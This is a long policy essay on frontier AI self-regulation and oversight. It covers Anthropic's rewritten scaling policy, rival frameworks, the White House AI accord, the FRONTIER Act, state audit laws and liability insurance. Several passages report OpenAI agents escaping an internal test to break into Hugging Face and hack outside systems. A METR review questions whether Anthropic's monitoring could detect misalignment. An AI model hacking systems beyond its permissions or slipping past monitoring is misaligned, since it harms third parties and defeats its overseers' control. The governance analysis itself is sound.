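Anthropic's 2023 policy required certain safeguards at each level of capability. The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

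The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how it grew. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it could do so if even one rival had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise 16 months later.

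Anthropic also loosened smaller rules at about the time they became inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes on its website. In October 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first used its level-three protections, it decided that they didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic gave plausible reasons for some of these changes, such as that longer intervals allow better tests, but each change made the policy less likely to delay a model.

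Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding future ones, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still gives the company's reason, which it describes as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

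Gan's model supports part of this argument, since a developer that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule would. But in the model, slowing down alone still makes a catastrophe less likely, whereas Anthropic thinks that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic is right only if its presence at the frontier prevents more danger than its own models create. Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, even if that belief is mistaken.

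Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he thought the old policy was badly designed. Its next level would have required protection against theft by governments, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. A rule that could require such a long pause also gives staff a reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold.

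Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against bioweapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would have little reason to follow.

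He also doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, a view that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official reason. If he is right, developers are unlikely to reach the kind of equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm holds back because the other does.

Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still saw the end of the old promise as a loss. Under that promise, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, because Anthropic would have sacrificed so much by pausing. Publishing a report that admits to a high risk while defending the decision to go ahead takes much less sacrifice, so it should persuade fewer people. They also worried that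 some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken theirs without becoming more open in return. They argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. That judgment of the rewrite seems right to me. But the rewrite is less reassuring about self-regulation, because it removed the most demanding promise in the industry's best-known safety policy before anyone had to act on it.

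### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its most dangerous internal ones. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and it meets some of them. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards in October, almost three months early.

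An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. Its promises to delay development and deployment cover only "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. The promise to match a competitor's better safeguard is not limited to highly capable models.

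| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
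| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

I inferred the last row from what the appendix leaves out, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But the models of racing predict the most danger in a close race with a careless rival. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, much as Anthropic promises to do in the first row.

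The promises also depend on "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals, whose best models are often secret. Without that evidence, Anthropic wouldn't have to delay. If every frontier developer had outside evaluators who could report on its safeguards, the promise to match careful competitors would be much more likely to take effect.

Anthropic may already be close to the "highly capable" threshold. In November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which is near the policy's definition, though METR measured only well-specified tasks. Later that month Anthropic activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for automated research, the promises to delay are now in force.

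Once the threshold is crossed, outside review also becomes compulsory, but only if the risk report is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. At other times, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, can ask for a review. The trust must also approve the reviewers. They can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income, which partly addresses the worry about auditors who need their clients' fees. They receive an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can block them from publishing confidential information but nothing else. However, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy will usually have made their decision by then, and the reviewers can't overrule it.

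### How other developers treat careless rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also adopted policies that allow them to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

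OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check, because releases are public. Google DeepMind doesn't specify what a rival would have to do. Anthropic no longer needs an exception for most future safeguards, since it doesn't promise them unconditionally. But if it justifies a decision by citing the dangers rivals already create, its board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

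These clauses resemble the strategy in the repeated game, where each developer accepts oversight until another refuses. They give a developer that values its rivals' restraint a reason to keep its own safeguards. But one developer's careless release could permit all the others to be less careful, just when the shared danger has increased. A company that can't see inside its rivals may also underestimate their safeguards and weaken its own by mistake.

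### What an invited reviewer could see

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best example so far of what outside review can achieve. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It argued that the models probably couldn't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably stop most of the remaining harm.

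METR published its assessment on October 20, under the title *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

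The review is good evidence that an invited reviewer can be candid. It also shows why access matters, because a reader of the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. But a safety case based on a model's limited abilities quickly goes out of date. On METR's trend, time horizons grew about 1.8-fold in the three months between July and the review's publication. By the time the public learned that the July models were probably safe because their abilities were limited, Anthropic may well have been using more capable ones.

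Anthropic has since given METR much broader access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praised Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but thought that, because both have intellectual property to protect, neither had delivered the full "employee-like" access it promised.

### From separate promises to a common accord

After individual companies' promises ran into problems, some developers began to ask for limits on everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a public letter of that name, which had appeared in July. He wrote that talk of a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He thought they now could, and that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the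 danger.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, which is close to how nuclear operators came to see one another's accidents after Three Mile Island.

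His plan had three steps, and Anthropic took only one of them on its own, which was to admit embedded evaluators. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an agreement that includes authoritarian countries, would slow development much more and need other people's consent. This division fits the theory well, because evaluators may take up some staff time and reduce Anthropic's secrecy, but they needn't delay its next model.

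On September 29, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. Finally, a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

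The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. It also has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It doesn't limit how fast companies may improve their models, so Gan expects the race to continue at full speed. Nvidia, one of the signatories, sells the chips that the others use to compete, and would have had a strong commercial reason not to sign if it had expected the accord to slow them down.

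The accord had no deadlines for two months. On December 3 the administration met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and announced the first deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The promise about the boards is weaker, because the companies "will aim to" have their independent committees meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

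These pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out on December 6. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, so if those count, the deadline mainly affects the other four companies. The deadline is still a step forward for companies that had invited less scrutiny, and a fixed date lets the public see who missed it.

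### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, and this time Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

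In Gan's model, a developer that delays six weeks while its rivals don't loses about 4 percent of its expected payoff. For a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic hoped for when preparing to sell shares, that would be about $80 billion. The real cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic continued research on a smaller scale and had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the essay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, which suggests investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss, though other news may have moved the price.

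Another of Anthropic's experiments roughly indicates how much more a developer will accept if its rivals must accept it too. After the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. He is therefore asking for a wait four to six times as long when every developer must observe it. The models of racing predict a difference in this direction, although the 14-day wait is only a trial and Anthropic may lengthen it.

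### What companies ask of lawmakers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, including the waiting period. Frontier developers would also have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, admit embedded evaluators, and undergo tests and audits by a government agency or licensed private bodies. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use, including when a model's safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. States could go further than the federal law in most areas.

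Amodei also rejects the incentive that Ball's scheme depends on, which is protection from liability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation shouldn't give a company that protection, and that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, is therefore asking for outside checks without legal protection in return. This suggests that some developers want oversight for other reasons, though it doesn't refute Ball, who was trying to attract developers who would otherwise refuse.

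Anthropic had been less demanding in private. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators wouldn't have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

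Six weeks later Amodei took a stricter public position on all three points. He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism. The draft may also have been an estimate of what Congress would pass. A confidential bill is normally better evidence than an essay of what a company will settle for, because it is written for lawmakers. The essay is more useful for learning how the company wants the public to see it, though critics can also hold the company to it later.

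OpenAI has backed compulsory audits in Illinois, allegedly fought them in other states, proposed that developers hire their own auditors and supported a limit on its liability. A developer might take all these positions because it wants an audit it can easily pass. It might also take them because it sincerely favors audits but dislikes the details of particular bills, or prefers one set of rules to many.

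### Doing enough to avoid a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a law have to spend time and money organizing and lobbying for it. If companies do enough voluntarily, the remaining benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort.

In a simple version, let *L* be what the law would be worth to the public, *K* the cost of campaigning for it and *V* the value of the companies' voluntary measures. The public campaigns only if

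*L* − *K* > *V*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law is worth 10 to its supporters and campaigning for it would cost them 6. Companies can then prevent the law with voluntary measures worth 4. If a scandal makes supporters easier to organize and the cost falls to 2, companies have to offer 8. They do more when the political threat is stronger, but still less than the law would require. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals, where US companies reduced their releases more in places with higher membership of conservation groups.

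Companies have to promise more when the public doubts they will keep their word. If the public thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that they will, and campaigning costs 2, companies would have to promise measures worth 16 to prevent a law worth 10, so they would do better to accept the law. An independent auditor could make a smaller promise believable. A developer might therefore welcome private auditors purely to avoid a public regulator, and it would have some reason to choose auditors the public trusts.

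### Telling the motives apart

A developer might also accept oversight because it fears a shared disaster, because it wants rivals to slow down too, or because costly rules would protect it from newcomers. Real companies probably have several of these motives. The table shows what a developer with only one motive would do.

| Motive | Costly steps that rivals don't match | An exemption for small developers | A binding speed limit for the frontier | If the threat of a new law fades |
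|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of shared disaster | Takes some | Accepts it while they pose little danger | Supports it | Keeps its safeguards |
| Binding rivals | Takes none | Accepts it while they are far behind | Supports it | Still asks for common rules |
| Protecting incumbents | Takes none | Opposes it | Opposes it, unless it mainly slows challengers | Still asks for expensive rules |
| Forestalling law | Takes those the public will notice | Doesn't mind | Opposes it | Drops its safeguards |

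A wish to protect incumbents explains Anthropic's position least well. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, and in its policy the company also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A start-up that reached the frontier would face the full cost, but audit fees are small compared with the price of training a frontier model. The best evidence for this motive is Amodei's support for export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors, though he also argues for them on security grounds.

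A wish to forestall strict laws explains the accord better than it explains Amodei's essay. Companies signed the accord after a summer of alarming incidents, and it commits them to checks they largely control. But it also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company that wanted only to avoid a strict law would be unlikely to ask for regulators who could stop its training runs, unless it was sure that nobody would grant the request. The leaked bill is a reason to keep suspecting this.

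The history of the earlier safety policies is also evidence against the idea that developers used them to forestall regulation, at least successfully. Williams and Freund note that the policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky had hoped from the start that voluntary practices would inform regulation.

The timing of Anthropic's commitments can't settle whether it acted out of fear of AI's dangers or out of political caution. In February, when Karnofsky considered strong regulation unlikely, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and from September it took on new commitments. Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because the political threat had grown in between. Actualno also notes that Amodei's second essay appeared as Anthropic prepared for the Democrats to take control of Congress in January. But the danger had grown as well.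 The break-in at Hugging Face and the faster pace of research gave a frightened developer and a politically cautious one the same reason to act.

Fear of disaster is even harder to separate from a wish to bind rivals, because danger is a large part of the reason to bind them. Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence of fear, since a company interested only in common rules would have waited for those rules before acting. But Anthropic is trying 14 days alone and wants 60 to 90 from everyone, which suggests that it also wants to bind rivals. I think both motives are real at Anthropic, and that the wish to bind rivals limits how much it will do out of fear.

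There is less evidence about the other signatories. OpenAI paused some development after its agents escaped, and Altman said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, fear of disaster did little to restrain the executives until an incident had happened.

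The next few months may provide better evidence of developers' motives. If Congress overrode state AI laws without adding rules of its own, the threat of regulation would fade while the danger remained, and a developer that was only trying to forestall a law would let its auditors' contracts lapse. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining. If a rival has just released a much stronger model and Anthropic still waits, the delay would be hard to explain by commercial motives.

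## Rules designed to keep developers under oversight

The most direct way to stop developers from opting out of private oversight is to require it by law. A legal requirement can influence developers that neither want a certificate nor fear a lawsuit, but its effect depends on whether they expect the government to enforce it while enforcement can still make a difference.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

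The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the main proposal in Congress. It sorts developers into three tiers, with money measured over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to | Report serious safety incidents; publish a report on each new model it releases |
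| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks; hire a yearly auditor to check that it follows the framework |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO |

The yearly auditor checks only whether a company follows its own rules, while the IVO has to judge whether those rules, and the company's monitoring and safeguards, are good enough. The IVO's job explicitly includes the developer's internal use of its models, so a developer couldn't avoid the IVO by not releasing its best system.

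The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. Safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

That test is most lenient for the systems that worry Leicht. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's safeguards leave a 5 percent chance of a $20 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 trillion. A customer service model that brings $50 billion in benefits would fail, but a system expected to add $10 trillion to the economy would pass. The test also compares having the model now with having no model, rather than with having the same model a month later. If another month of safety work would cut the chance of disaster from 5 to 1 percent, waiting would prevent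 $800 billion of expected harm, but the system would pass without that work.

After each IVO report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has 7 days to say whether the fixes would be enough. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make those fixes, though it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

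A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. A single year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, far less than the $5 billion that waiting would cost the transformative developer in the earlier example. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and the developer would find a court order harder to treat as a business expense.

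The bill gives IVOs a reason to report faults to the government, which partly offsets their incentive to please the developers who pay them. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer didn't make. But victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its license.

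The IVO requirement would also start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients. If the bill became law at the end of January 2027 and Commerce licensed such an IVO as soon as the 180 days ended, developers would have until the end of July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If its forecast is right, the requirement could take effect after the deployment that most needed checking.

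### Where the bill stands

The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance it without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

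The biggest change is that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, so Congress would be replacing the yearly audit that Illinois already requires. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state law made it harmful overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of November 19 would override only weaker state laws, but it found no new bill text a week later.

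Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says bipartisan laws are possible but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

### What California and Connecticut enacted

Gabriel Weil's July essay in AI Frontiers, on developers hiring their own referees, says that California's SB 813, which would have let developers earn a shield from tort claims, had failed. The bill became law in September, but without the shield.

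The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how lawmakers removed certified developers' protection from lawsuits. An early version made certification a defense to claims for injury or property damage. A later version offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The law doesn't require courts to count the audit in the developer's favor, and a court might well have considered the audit without the law.

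This leaves developers little legal reason to hire an IVO. In the earlier example, a full shield saved the developer of the ordinary product $475 million in expected damages. Without the shield, an audit would have to cut those damages by nearly a third for certification to pay for itself. An audit might persuade juries that much, but a developer couldn't count on it. The state has until January 1, 2028, to decide what an IVO must do to qualify.

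Connecticut kept more of the incentive. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot that lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers, their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely. That may attract developers of ordinary products. The developer of transformative AI in the example turned down even a full shield, so neither state's law would change its mind.

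### Charging developers in advance

Weil's essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead of verifiers. Developers would have to pay premiums before anything goes wrong. Unlike an auditor, an insurer risks its own money when it approves a reckless developer.

Insurers have policed new technologies before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how property insurers funded the development of safety standards for electrical equipment. His best evidence on catastrophes comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

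AI risk will probably be harder to price than reactor risk, because frontier developers replace their models every few months, while a reactor changes little from year to year. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers also can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they claim are real. According to an article in Fortune (2026), independent verifiers could give insurers the evidence they lack. If so, insurance would work better alongside compulsory verification than in place of it. Trout thinks even crude prices would help, because a premium based on a company's size and the scale of its deployments still rises as the company takes more risk.

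Insurers would find it much harder to cover a catastrophe than to price one. Trout says that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for lawsuits over far smaller harms. Suppose that waiting for an audit would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the policy covered $20 billion, which commercial insurers might offer, the insurer's expected losses would fall by $200 million. A premium discount of that size wouldn't persuade the transformative developer to accept a delay that costs it $5 billion. The policy would have to cover $500 billion for the discount to offset that cost.

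If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, an insurer could still stop the developer by refusing to cover it. But $20 billion is only 2 percent of the harm in a $1 trillion disaster, so the insurer might demand too little care. It might also refuse to cover any developer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their terrorism cover or left the market, and major building projects stalled until the government stepped in. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way, compulsory insurance would shut down the industry, and Congress would probably suspend the requirement.

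The largest companies could also insure themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive only moves money within a company and gives no outsider a say, so a law that relied on insurers to check developers would have to rule out captives.

The government could charge for the harm that insurers can't cover. Trout (2024) proposed charging developers of models above a certain size a risk-based fee for each training run. If the fee reflected the whole harm, cutting the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point would save the developer $10 billion, which is more than the delay costs. However, Trout recommended basing the fee on the amount of computing used, adjusted for better algorithms. That would discourage large training runs, but a developer would pay the same whether or not it waited for an audit.

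Catastrophe bonds could also raise money before a disaster. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, investors would put up the money, a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors regular interest. The investors would lose their money if a disaster met the bond's definition. The money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, and regulators could require a minimum amount of bonds as a condition of a license. But somebody would have to define the disaster in advance, and some of the worst disasters would leave no one alive to receive the money.

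### Making every rival wait

None of these payments keeps a developer from falling behind its rivals, which was the largest loss in the earlier example. A supervised industry body with compulsory membership, like the AI version of FINRA that Thomas proposes, could prevent most of that loss by giving every member the same waiting period. This should work even on a developer that expects to transform the economy, because it would not fall behind the other members.

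Trout prefers a *mutual*, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. AI companies would insure one another and pay premiums based on their risks, so each would have a financial stake in the others' safety. US nuclear utilities have such a mutual, as well as the institute that inspects their plants. But if membership were voluntary, a developer that expected to win the race could stay out and insure itself.

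A law could create a similar interest by making developers partly liable for one another's catastrophes (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Suppose one of three developers causes $100 billion of harm and can pay only $40 billion. If the other two had to split the rest, each would owe $30 billion. A developer that saw a 2 percent yearly chance of such a disaster at a careless rival would face an expected cost of $600 million a year, and would have good reason to want an inspector inside that rival. But careful companies would pay for careless ones, and the payment would come after the disaster, which is the same timing problem that ordinary damages have.

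Antitrust law is an obstacle to joint restraint. When competitors agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, and the agreement can look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. A mutual would have some protection, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, and Trout notes that a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude an AI company. Expelling a member for breaking a safety rule isn't arbitrary, but the expelled company could argue in court that it was, which would weaken the threat of expulsion, one of the mutual's strongest.

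An industry body would face less legal risk if Congress created it and an agency approved its rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for FINRA. Its members would then be following public rules rather than a private agreement. The agency could also reject rules that served mainly to keep out newcomers or raise prices. But it couldn't send inspectors into a Chinese developer's data centers, so waiting would still put American members at some disadvantage.

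### Checks that keep up with the models

A developer also waits less if an auditor is already embedded in the company when it finishes a model. An embedded auditor might save the transformative developer as much time as the lenient auditor in the earlier example, but without skipping any checks.

Yearly audits can't offer this, and they go out of date as models improve. The FRONTIER Act calls for ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months. If an IVO realizes an earlier finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

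Insurers have already made a similar change in cybersecurity. Trout writes that they used to rely on long yearly questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. But checking a computer for known weaknesses is much easier than checking whether an AI model or its developer is hiding something. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can't yet rule out such deception.

The main drawback for the developer is that an evaluator who is always present sees more of its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test that reduces this problem. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Google didn't see AVERI's questions either. After both sides approved the code that would run in a sealed part of Google's computer system,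 the weights and questions went there in encrypted form. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. This method protects secrets while an outsider tests a model's answers, but not during the rest of an IVO's work, such as reading internal messages or checking whether staff follow the safety rules.

### A government that can stop a deployment

An evaluator who finds a serious danger still has to get the company to act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

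Leicht thinks that a government has a much clearer way to stop a deployment in advance than private bodies do. But it would need much the same expertise as those bodies to use that power well, because officials can recognize a dangerous model only if they also examine ordinary ones. Leicht could accept the cost of building this expertise twice. He worries more that once private bodies handle the everyday problems, politicians will see little reason to pay for government experts, and the state will lose its ability to intervene before that ability is needed.

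Ball and other supporters of private oversight doubt that a single public regulator would oversee AI well. In AI Frontiers' summary of their case, officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve. Leicht shares much of this preference for markets and fears that heavy-handed intervention could limit the uses of AI erratically. These are good arguments against letting one agency write all the technical standards, but weaker ones against giving it a narrow power to stop a dangerous model, because competition doesn't give private verifiers the authority to issue legal orders.

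The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. An initial order could last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without a warning if the danger was too close to allow for one. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it.

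A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, still less than the $5 billion the delay would cost. But anyone who willfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. Prison may deter executives who are willing to let the company pay a fine, and the threat would keep its force if money stopped mattering, though it still requires a working court.

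The government can use this power only if it learns of the danger in time. The bill creates a senior Commerce official for AI security but leaves most of the detailed inspection to IVOs, so the loss of expertise that Leicht fears could still happen. The bill also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on these grounds by any other means. If Commerce were too weak or too slow, no other part of the federal government could step in.

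The Commerce Department might also be reluctant to confront a powerful company. In November, lawmakers criticized the commerce secretary for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer that the department had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. The department replied that it had followed proper procedure, according to Lau and colleagues.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied. These limits would exclude many of the dangers of internal deployment.

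### Exemptions for national security

A government might also release the most advanced developers from private oversight altogether. Leicht expects a developer that works closely with the government to argue that its secrets wouldn't be safe with a private body, or that compliance would slow it in a race with another country. He thinks the argument about secrets is much easier to make against private overseers than against government inspectors. A few favored developers could then escape the rules that bind the rest, and those few would probably include the ones closest to deploying transformative AI.

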